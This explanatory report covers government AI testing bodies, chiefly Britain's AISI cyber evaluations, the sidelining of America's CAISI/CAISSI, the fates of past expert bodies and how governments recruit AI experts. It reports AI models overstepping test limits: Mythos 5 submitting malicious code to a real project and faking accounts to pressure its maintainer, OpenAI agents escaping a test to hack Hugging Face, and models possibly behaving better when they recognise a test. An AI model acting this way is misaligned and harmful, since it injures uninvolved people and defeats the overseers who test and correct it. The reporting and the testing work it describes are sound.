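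GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and no security team watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the results don't mean that any OpenAI customer can break into any company. We don't know how much the error helped. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error can't explain why the newer models did so much better.

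Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of winning 12 times in a row. But after a perfect score, AISI can no longer use Zero Energy to distinguish this model from a better one. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). In April AISI had said it would develop networks with active monitoring and real-time defence, which would better show how the models would do against an alert company.

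AISI has also estimated how soon such abilities spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Knowing this gap is probably more useful for planning than knowing the test score. If the pattern holds, a minister who hears that a restricted model can do something dangerous has roughly half a year before almost anyone can get a model that does the same.

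### An accident in AISI's own tests

In July 2026 AISI discovered that models in its cyber tests had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

AISI published a report on the incident and improved the isolation and monitoring of its tests. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) followed in October with an analysis of why the model had gone beyond its limits. Anthropic also did its own analysis. A committee that only reads other people's results could not have had this accident, but a government that tests dangerous AI itself takes on some of the same risks as a laboratory that handles dangerous germs and needs similar precautions.

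### What has changed because of AISI?

AISI's clearest effects are on companies' products. Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none found by its American counterpart. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

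Companies have their own reasons to fix such flaws, so AISI probably has the most influence when safety is also in their commercial interest. Cases in which a company delayed or abandoned a profitable model because of AISI's advice are much harder to find. The fixes also have limits, since the red team keeps finding gaps in new models.

AISI has good access to the centre of government. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his office published their four-page letter the next day. They warned that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they said they were highly uncertain. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

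Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on the day his office published it. He said he wanted an international agreement on AI while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). SAGE's behavioural scientists, by contrast, felt that their advice vanished into a black hole. However, the letter may have strengthened a policy that Burnham was already forming, since he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter.

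AISI's part in other decisions is harder to isolate. In October the government announced plans to change the law and improve its response to AI security incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). By then Britain had also seen real attacks, which may have persuaded more people than a simulation did. Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

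### Can AISI work without legal powers?

AISI cannot require a company to hand over a model, correct a flaw or postpone a release. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without first giving it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI was still able to test OpenAI's Astra model the same week.

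It soon emerged that the decision was not entirely Anthropic's. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. An American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and that these were "American companies". The request came to light two days after the companies launched three more models, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

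The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the two news reports. The gap must have been longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had withheld it since the start of September.

The best argument for the voluntary system is that companies may be more open with testers who can't punish them. American pilots report their errors to NASA for much the same reason. But NASA can learn a lot even if many pilots don't report, whereas AISI can't test a model early if its maker refuses to share it.

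A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. AISI would then depend less on companies' goodwill, but the law could not overrule the American government. If the American government forbade a company to share a model with British testers, the company would have to keep it off the British market. That might still be better than having the public use a model AISI has not tested, though it would not stop a foreign criminal from using the model against British targets.

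Members of Parliament have begun to ask whether voluntary commitments are enough. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in September whether the government was considering new legal requirements. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked what rules existed for reporting such incidents.

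### What AISI can't see and doesn't publish

AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. It has a good reason for this when a finding would show people how to get round a model's safeguards. But outsiders can't tell whether AISI missed something, whether a company ignored a warning or whether ministers have exaggerated a result. AISI could reduce the problem by publishing the number of serious flaws it reported to companies and the number they fixed before release, without describing the flaws.

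AISI also has an incomplete view of how companies make their models. The Star reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while AISI says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be partly right if companies explain some of their methods informally but withhold the important details.

This gap matters because tests of a finished model can mislead. A model might behave better when it recognises a test, a possibility AISI is studying, and knowing how the company trained the model could help testers interpret the results. The directors' letter also warned that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that AI could soon improve itself without human involvement. That work happens inside the companies, long before a new model is ready for AISI's pre-release tests.

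Some critics worry about AISI's ties to the industry. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic, though he sold his stake after joining. In her letter, Onwurah raised a similar concern about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a lobbying job with Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public research funder. Her complaint was not about AISI, but AISI recruits from the same small group of people.

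AISI would struggle to recruit from anywhere but the AI companies, because few people outside them have worked on the most advanced models. Japan's nuclear regulator shows the danger of not hiring from industry, since its inspectors knew less than the companies they inspected. Many of AISI's staff gave up far higher pay to work there, which suggests that they are not mainly serving their old employers' interests. But selling their shares removes only a financial conflict. Staff who expect to return to an AI company may still hesitate to offend it, so the rules for leaving AISI matter as much as the rules for joining.

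### Institutes in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. The Star's shorter list includes China and India as well as close British allies. Many of these bodies are much smaller than AISI and have a different place in the state. Japan's institute, founded in 2024, belongs to a public agency for information technology and coordinates work across several ministries. Singapore put its institute in a university. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, which works out at less than a tenth of AISI's budget per year. In 2025 Leung travelled to Australia to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the following year.

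Small institutes can still contribute by sharing the work. In July 2025 several took part in a joint exercise to improve tests of AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. Several national institutes also use Inspect, AISI's testing software, so they don't have to write their own and can compare results more easily. But a mistake in the shared software could mislead all of them at once. The three centres that tracked asteroid 2024 YR4 guarded against a shared error by calculating its orbit separately.

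## Why are standing expert bodies abolished or sidelined?

The US government still funds CAISSI, the American counterpart of AISI, but made its biggest AI decisions of summer 2026 largely without it. That year the centre also lost two directors and some of its freedom to publish, and it has had three names in three years. Yet CAISSI ought to have an easier job than AISI, because most of the companies whose models AISI tests are American. According to Transformer, it is also widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended.

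### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). No law established it, and it depended on voluntary agreements with AI companies. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from its name. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

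NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's present duties. The center leads unclassified tests of whether AI models could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, and examines foreign models for hidden weaknesses. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". That last duty may conflict with the testing, because an agency that defends American products abroad has some reason not to find fault with them.

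The centre continued testing under its new name. In September, NIST (2025) reported on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The administration had good reason to welcome these useful findings.

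### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lasted four days. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process. The Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

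Both accounts could be true, since the Commerce Department did not explain its change of mind. The administration was in dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. A government has good reason to ask whether a tester is too close to a former employer, but hostility to Anthropic is a better explanation here, because Burns had also worked for OpenAI and no one seems to have objected to that. The hostility had limits, since the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time, as Mitchell notes.

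The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May it removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no reason.

### The decisions of June 2026

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to a letter from a Republican senator to two White House officials (Budd, 2026), the order told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack, and to decide which models were powerful enough to fall under the new system. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested models for hacking ability, and some officials complained that the order was giving its work to a new group.

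A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The centre could still test models and share the results inside government.

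Then the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos and Fable. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says that the government restricted both models to citizens and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, had apparently tested the model only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer nevertheless describes the decision as the result of a struggle between people with influence over the president, including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and several business leaders.

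Transformer repeats a list of seven officials who took part in the first White House discussions, none of them from CAISI. Fall had technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access to the models. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Wiles did not usually deal with AI policy but was receptive to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

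We don't know what CAISSI found in its test, so we can't say whether the government ignored the results. Perhaps they supported the controls and nobody needed to hear more. But the government restricted the models and then changed course within weeks, and most of the people arguing on each side had not tested them. CAISSI also had only a peripheral role in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

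### What does CAISSI still publish?

The centre published some research after news of the order, so ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) was too broad when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which the centre published on 17 July, more than five weeks after that news, judged this Chinese model to be about as capable overall as an American one released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one released four months earlier. AISI's estimate of the gap was similar. Also in July, the two institutes published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model.

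CAISSI has also published guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives companies ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that go beyond their instructions during training or testing. They include keeping evidence, checking containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government. In late November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability somebody gains from using AI.

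Since June, however, NIST's list of the centre's releases shows no assessment of an American company's model. The order may have changed less than this suggests, because such assessments were already rare. The last joint pre-release test on the list dates from before the centre was renamed. The order either stopped reports that were about to appear or made an existing practice official. The centre still tells American companies how to measure danger, but the measurements it publishes are mainly of their Chinese competitors' models.

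Even the assessments of Chinese models may have become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that CAISSI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda. Trump had directed the centre in his AI Action Plan to research these subjects and publish where appropriate. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment covers capabilities, safeguards and security, but includes no comparison of party narratives like the one from 2025.

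### The move towards the White House

Fall resigned in July after three months. An official indicated that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The department's April announcement had called him the next director without mentioning this. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

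By October the centre had its third name, CAISSI, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally.

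Some critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. They have good reason to, given Cairncross's part in the order to stop publishing. An informal arrangement also leaves fewer records than a formal transfer, so Congress would have trouble finding out who had changed a report.

Others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. June's events support them too, because the White House left the centre out of its discussions, which suggests it had little independence worth protecting. In July Kratsios told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported. Its regular budget had been $10 million for three years in a row.

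AISI's experience suggests that being close to power is not a problem in itself. Its former technology chief also advised the prime minister, and its directors' warning reached him within a day. But AISI had its own directors and could publish results awkward for companies. CAISSI has moved closer to the centre of government, but it has no permanent director and its public reporting is in doubt. If the White House lets it publish a critical assessment of an American model, the optimists' case will be much stronger.

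### Nixon and his scientists

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House, giving it ready access to him. Its members were mostly eminent university scientists who served part-time, and in its first years they had great influence on weapons and space policy.

The committee's relations with the president worsened under Johnson and Nixon. Some members opposed the Vietnam War, and several scientists connected with the committee spoke publicly against Nixon's plans for missile defence. In 1970 Richard Garwin, then a committee member, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted. He had led a confidential study of the aircraft for the White House. Congress stopped funding the airliner in 1971.

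Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, along with the White House science office. The usual explanation, and probably the main one, is that committee members had dissented publicly. But the committee had been losing influence for years as presidents turned to other advisers on defence, and Nixon had already stopped using it.

Congress restored a White House science office by law in 1976, but the law did not require presidents to fill it promptly. In his first term, Trump went almost two years without a confirmed director.

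### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that it would not have to rely on the president's experts. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board. It wrote about 750 studies on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing. By the end, it had roughly 140 full-time staff and a budget of about $22 million a year.

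Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut government spending, starting with Congress's own budget. They said that other bodies could do the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and that its reports took too long. A major study might take two years, and Congress had often voted by then. Some Republicans also thought OTA leaned to the left, and remembered its doubts about Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. The House narrowly voted to keep a smaller version, but the final budget provided only enough money to close the office, which it did in September 1995.

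Closing one small office saved about 1% of what Congress spent on itself, so money can't have been the whole reason. But the closure was a visible way to keep a promise, and cutting every committee's budget by 1% would have annoyed far more people.

The even-handedness of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) may have contributed to its abolition. Bruce Bimber, a political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that having to serve both parties pushed the office towards neutrality. This gave it few enemies, but members of Congress had little reason to defend an office whose reports supported neither side. OTA also worked mainly for committee chairs, and the Democratic chairs had just lost their posts.

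The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, took over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It wrote its first technology assessment in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. GAO's reports now include policy options, as OTA's did, but GAO spends most of its time checking whether existing programmes work. In 2025 House members proposed cutting its budget by about half, but the final law kept it roughly level. GAO had angered politicians at least as often as OTA had, but both parties use its audits against each other, and the majority party knows it will want them when it is next in the minority.

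### Two committees in 2025

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated serious hacking incidents, much as accident investigators study air crashes. Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its members came from government and industry. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email, and blamed the company's security culture. By January 2025 it was examining how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks. That month, just after Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members and the inquiry stopped.

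The department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees at once, saying that it wanted to prevent the misuse of resources. This stopped the inquiry into how the hackers got in. Although the timing looks suspicious, the simplest explanation is that nobody thought the inquiry important enough to make an exception.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should receive. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, dismissed all 17 members. He accused the committee of conflicts of interest and said he had to replace every member to restore public trust. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of them known for criticising vaccines or the response to Covid-19. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending that every baby receive a hepatitis B vaccine at birth.

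Medical organisations sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge in Boston suspended the appointments of 13 of Kennedy's members and the votes the new committee had taken. He found that the government had probably broken a 1972 law that requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced. He did not reinstate the dismissed members, so the committee was left with hardly any members. The health department said it expected a higher court to overturn the decision.

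### Which bodies are vulnerable?

Bad news only partly explains why governments abolish or sideline expert bodies. The explanation fits Nixon's committee well, but it fits CAISI less well, because CAISI's best-known public findings were about Chinese models and pleased the administration. GAO has delivered bad news for a century and still exists. Since surviving bodies also issue unwelcome reports, looking only at those that were abolished or sidelined can exaggerate the role such reports played.

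Slowness doesn't explain much either. It was a fair complaint about OTA, but CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 just 22 days after the model's release. The vaccine committee met several times a year and made decisions at its meetings.

A body does seem more vulnerable when few people would suffer from its closure. OpenAI has asked the government to strengthen CAISSI, Budd asked the White House to let it publish, and Khanna demanded to know why it had no permanent director. But none of them would lose anything immediately if it closed. The people who would gain most from early warning of a dangerous model don't know that they would, and neither did the people who stood to benefit from an inquiry into hacked telephone networks.

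Expert bodies are more vulnerable when they depend on one patron. Nixon could end his committee alone because it served only him, whereas JASON survived the Pentagon's attempt to drop it because a nuclear agency and Congress also wanted its work. OTA is a partial exception because it served dozens of congressional committees. But they all drew on the same budget, so they could not fund the office themselves once the leaders of Congress wanted to close it.

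An expert body's legal powers affect how politicians sideline it. A government that dislikes CAISSI's advice can choose not to ask for it, because no company or official has to follow that advice. The vaccine committee was harder to ignore, because federal law ties insurance coverage and a large programme of free vaccines for children to its recommendations. A health secretary who wanted different recommendations therefore had a strong reason to replace the committee's members. Giving an expert body more power is likely to make politicians take more interest in who sits on it.

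### Does a statute protect a body?

CAISSI, Nixon's committee and the cyber board all rested on decisions by the president or a department, so a later president or secretary could quickly undo them. A bill now before Congress would address this for CAISSI by putting it into law, but that remedy has a discouraging record.

| Body | Legal basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee | The president's decision | Nixon abolished it in 1973 |
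| Office of Technology Assessment | Act of Congress, 1972 | Congress stopped its funding in 1995 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order, 2021 | Its department dismissed the members in January 2025 |
| Vaccine committee | A department's decision, with duties under several laws | The health secretary replaced all the members in June 2025 |
| National Science Board | Act of Congress, 1950 | The White House dismissed all the members in April 2026 |
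| CAISSI | A department's decision | Still open, with an acting director |

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so the office still exists legally but has no staff or money. The National Science Board oversees the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research outside medicine. The board was established by law, and its members served six-year terms. The White House dismissed them all on a Friday and gave no reason until the following Monday, according to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026). That left the foundation with no board, director or deputy director.

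A statute is still worth having because it would stop a commerce secretary from closing CAISI by memo and give Congress a stronger claim to see the centre's work. It might also help the centre recruit people who worry that the job will disappear. But a law can't make a president listen to the centre or guarantee next year's budget. The rule on balanced committees provided the most effective legal protection in these cases, because it gave outsiders grounds to sue. Even then, the ruling came nine months after the dismissals, which is longer than many emergencies last.

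### Should elected leaders choose their own advisers?

Much of the abolition and sidelining of expert bodies can reasonably be defended as democratic, because voters elect presidents and not their scientific advisers. A president whose advisers attack his policies in public will stop confiding in them, so Nixon had some reason to complain about Garwin, even if Garwin was right about the supersonic airliner. Under American law, most advisory committees lapse after two years unless renewed, because an earlier Congress thought the government had too many. Committees can also outlive their usefulness, and Britain's experience with BSE suggests that long service may make it harder for members to admit a mistake.

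The argument is strongest for private advisers, who are useful only if the leader trusts them, and much weaker for a body that measures things. A president may reasonably refuse a laboratory's advice, but voters need its results to judge whether he was wise to refuse. Congress, which pays for CAISSI, needs them too. OTA's closure is easier to defend on democratic grounds than the order to CAISSI, because elected members of Congress voted on it in public and could explain their votes to their constituents.

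There may be a good security reason for the order, as there is for AISI's silence about some of its findings, and the NSA is better placed than a standards agency to handle such secrets. That would justify leaving out dangerous details, but hardly withholding every assessment of an American model, since AISI has published results for several of them without giving hackers instructions. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests have undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. Letting outsiders check its tests would therefore help this administration more than most.

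## How can a government recruit technical experts and keep them?

The experts a government needs for its AI testing body can earn far more at AI companies. AISI pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, though senior leaders can earn more, The Star reports. An American agency can pay an outside expert it appoints at most about $163,000 a year, the top basic rate on the ordinary federal pay scale in 2025. According to the Institute for Law & AI, leading researchers at the top AI companies earn millions of dollars a year, some of them $10 million or more.

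A researcher earning $2 million a year would give up about 92% of it to take the federal job. The loss would be about $3.7 million over two years and more than $18 million over ten. Even people willing to accept that loss may therefore do so only for a short time.

Recruiting experts is less difficult than comparisons with the highest earners suggest. Universities and non-profits pay much less than the leading companies, and a government can test a model without hiring the people who invented it. But it needs some staff who have worked on such models, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that this expertise remained concentrated in a handful of companies.

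In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists faster (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). These powers can help with some posts, but federal salaries are unlikely to match the best company offers.

### Why do some people come anyway?

Many of AISI's staff turned down pay packages worth millions, and some call their time there a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads its red team, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

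Unlike any AI company, AISI can offer experts the chance to test unreleased models from several competing companies. This depends on the companies' cooperation, so the job must have looked less appealing in autumn 2026, when AISI temporarily lost early access to new American models.

The Institute for Law & AI adds that government work gives people useful contacts and experience of how officials make decisions. These help someone who plans to return to industry or a university, but they are weaker reasons to stay in government for 20 years.

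### The American hiring routes

American agencies can bring in outside experts without the usual open competition. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by the Institute for Law & AI and two other research groups, compares the main ways to do this. "Surge capacity" here means outside experts a government has vetted and contracted in advance so they can start within days.

| Route | Who is eligible | Who pays | Main limits | Time to arrange |
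|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and FFRDCs who have worked there for at least 90 days | The agency, the home employer or both | Two years, with one extension of up to two more | Three to six months, sometimes a year |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Qualified people from any employer, or none | The agency, up to about $163,000 a year, unless the expert waives pay | No doing regular employees' work or covering staff shortages | Possibly quick, but often three to six months |
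| Schedule A appointment | Usually people from any employer; one category is only for university teachers | The agency | From 60 days a year to four years, depending on the category | Usually weeks or months |
| Special government employee (a status added to an appointment) | Anyone the agency expects to need for 130 days a year or less | The agency, and the outside employer may keep paying too | 130 days in any 365 | Decided during hiring |
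| Contract | Companies, universities and non-profits | The agency pays the contractor | No making decisions that belong to officials | Several months or more to set up, then weeks for each task |

Secondment can be the cheapest route, because the expert's home employer can keep paying the whole salary, or a charity can cover the cost. But the law doesn't allow secondments from for-profit companies, even those with a stated public purpose. An agency could borrow a researcher from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but not from Anthropic, which is a company of that kind.

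Secondments are also awkward to plan in advance. An agency can't certify a new organisation as eligible until it has a particular person to borrow, although the certificate is then permanent. The lending organisation can end a secondment at any time, so it may recall its expert when a crisis begins. One expert told the Institute for Law & AI that academics can struggle to get leave for government work even in ordinary times.

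Agencies can appoint company staff as experts and consultants. Those who work unpaid can keep drawing their company salaries, which avoids the pay problem, but they may not do work that the agency's regular employees already do. An agency with its own AI team could therefore find it harder to use these appointments than an agency without one, even though it would make better use of the help. Agencies have used such appointments sparingly. The Federal Trade Commission had nine unpaid experts and consultants in its 2021 budget year, and its inspector general found that it had no documented process for recruiting them.

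Schedule A is a collection of exceptions to normal hiring. The exception for a "critical hiring need" might bring someone in within days or a couple of weeks, but the appointment lasts only 30 days and can be extended once for another 30. If Steven Chu's advisers had joined the government this way when he formed his team during the Deepwater Horizon spill, their appointments would have run out, even with the extension, several days before BP closed the final cap. Appointments under other exceptions last longer, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, can create new exceptions without asking Congress.

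Special government employees face somewhat lighter ethics rules than regular staff, and they can receive a government salary and an outside salary for the same day's work. This makes the status useful for short emergencies, but it has also become controversial because members of DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, held it.

A contract lets an agency choose suppliers before a crisis and order work from them when needed. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, has long done this for emergency supplies and services. Agencies must still have employees who can judge a contractor's work and propose alternatives. The officials who dealt with BP in Houston could not have met that standard, and a contract would not have helped them.

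All these routes depend on staff who can recognise a good candidate. Federal hiring managers often know little about AI and tend to look for advanced degrees, which some highly skilled AI researchers don't have. New arrivals usually wait a few weeks for building passes, computers and access to files. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says that federal hiring rules make it hard for the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, to recruit and keep top technical staff.

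### Security clearance and citizenship

Experts may have to wait for a security clearance before the government can show them anything secret. A "Secret" clearance usually takes several months. A "Top Secret" clearance that includes access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours, colleagues and past employers. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency more than $5,000.

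Agencies can grant an interim clearance after an initial check, which may save several months, but some then restrict the person's work so tightly that the clearance is of little use. Agencies can also take weeks or months to accept a clearance that another agency has granted. Some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others overlook it after a few years, and this matters to recruiters in places like Silicon Valley.

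Only American citizens can get a full clearance, which also rules out many experts. Non-citizens received 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Testing a chatbot's safeguards doesn't always require state secrets, so agencies could use more foreign experts on unclassified work. They have good reason to be strict about classified work, since people who respond to an AI crisis might learn how to build a weapon or where the country's networks are weakest. To avoid delays, agencies can start background checks early, because they can't safely rush an investigation that takes a year.

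### Shares and divided interests

AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, which creates a conflict of interest if those staff also advise the government on AI. Under American rules the conflict can begin as soon as a company grants the shares, even if the employee can't sell them for years. Federal criminal law also bars government employees, including special government employees, from taking part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of an outside employer.

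One solution is for experts to sell their stakes, as AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, did with his stake in Anthropic. He called the choice "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Star reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. If a $100,000 stake had grown at the same rate, it would be worth $22.5 million, though in practice it would have grown less because the company issued new shares.

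Someone taking a long job in government might accept a loss like that, but an engineer needed for ten days almost certainly would not. Agencies can instead keep such people away from decisions that affect their employer, or grant a waiver in a particular case.

Excluding industry engineers can deprive the government of expertise it needs. If an OpenAI agent escapes from a test, OpenAI's engineers will probably understand it best, but they also have the most to gain from a reassuring account of what happened. Engineers from a rival company have less reason to play the problem down, but OpenAI may not want them to see how its model works. The best compromise is probably to make OpenAI's staff explain the system and leave the judgement to people with no stake in it, which only works if the government has such people.

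### The proposed reserve corps

The Institute for Law & AI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve of AI experts. A permanent office would recruit people by skill from companies, universities, non-profits and federally funded research and development centers, and apply for their security clearances as soon as they joined. They would keep their jobs until an agency asked for help and the office called them up as special government employees.

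Reservists would train together, perhaps twice a year, by working through a simulated crisis with federal agencies. The exercises could be held alongside AI conferences that many reservists already attend. Former officials told the institute that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion over who is in charge. Chu's team had this problem in Houston.

The government could pay reservists at normal federal rates while they served, or at higher rates if Congress allowed it. Employers could make up any difference from their usual salaries. The institute also wants reservists to have job protection like that of military reservists. It is less sure why employers would agree, but suggests better relations with government, public recognition or tax incentives as possible reasons.

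The institute considered four homes for the reserve:

| Possible home | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Prestige that would help recruitment | Few staff to run operations; a new president could lose interest |
| Department of Energy | Many scientists and long experience of working with outside laboratories | Emergency response is not its main job |
| Department of Homeland Security | Legal powers and experience in emergencies | Some AI company researchers said its reputation would put them off |
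| NIST | Knows the field through CAISSI | CAISSI is small, busy and inexperienced in crises |

The Department of Energy may be a better choice than the table suggests, because it already runs the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which works much like a reserve. A White House reserve would be the most exposed to politics, which is a serious objection because presidents have closed or ignored expert bodies before.

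### The reserve the government is building

Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, reads this as an implicit admission that the government can't permanently hire all the AI talent it would need in a crisis (ARI's *America's military is racing to integrate AI*).

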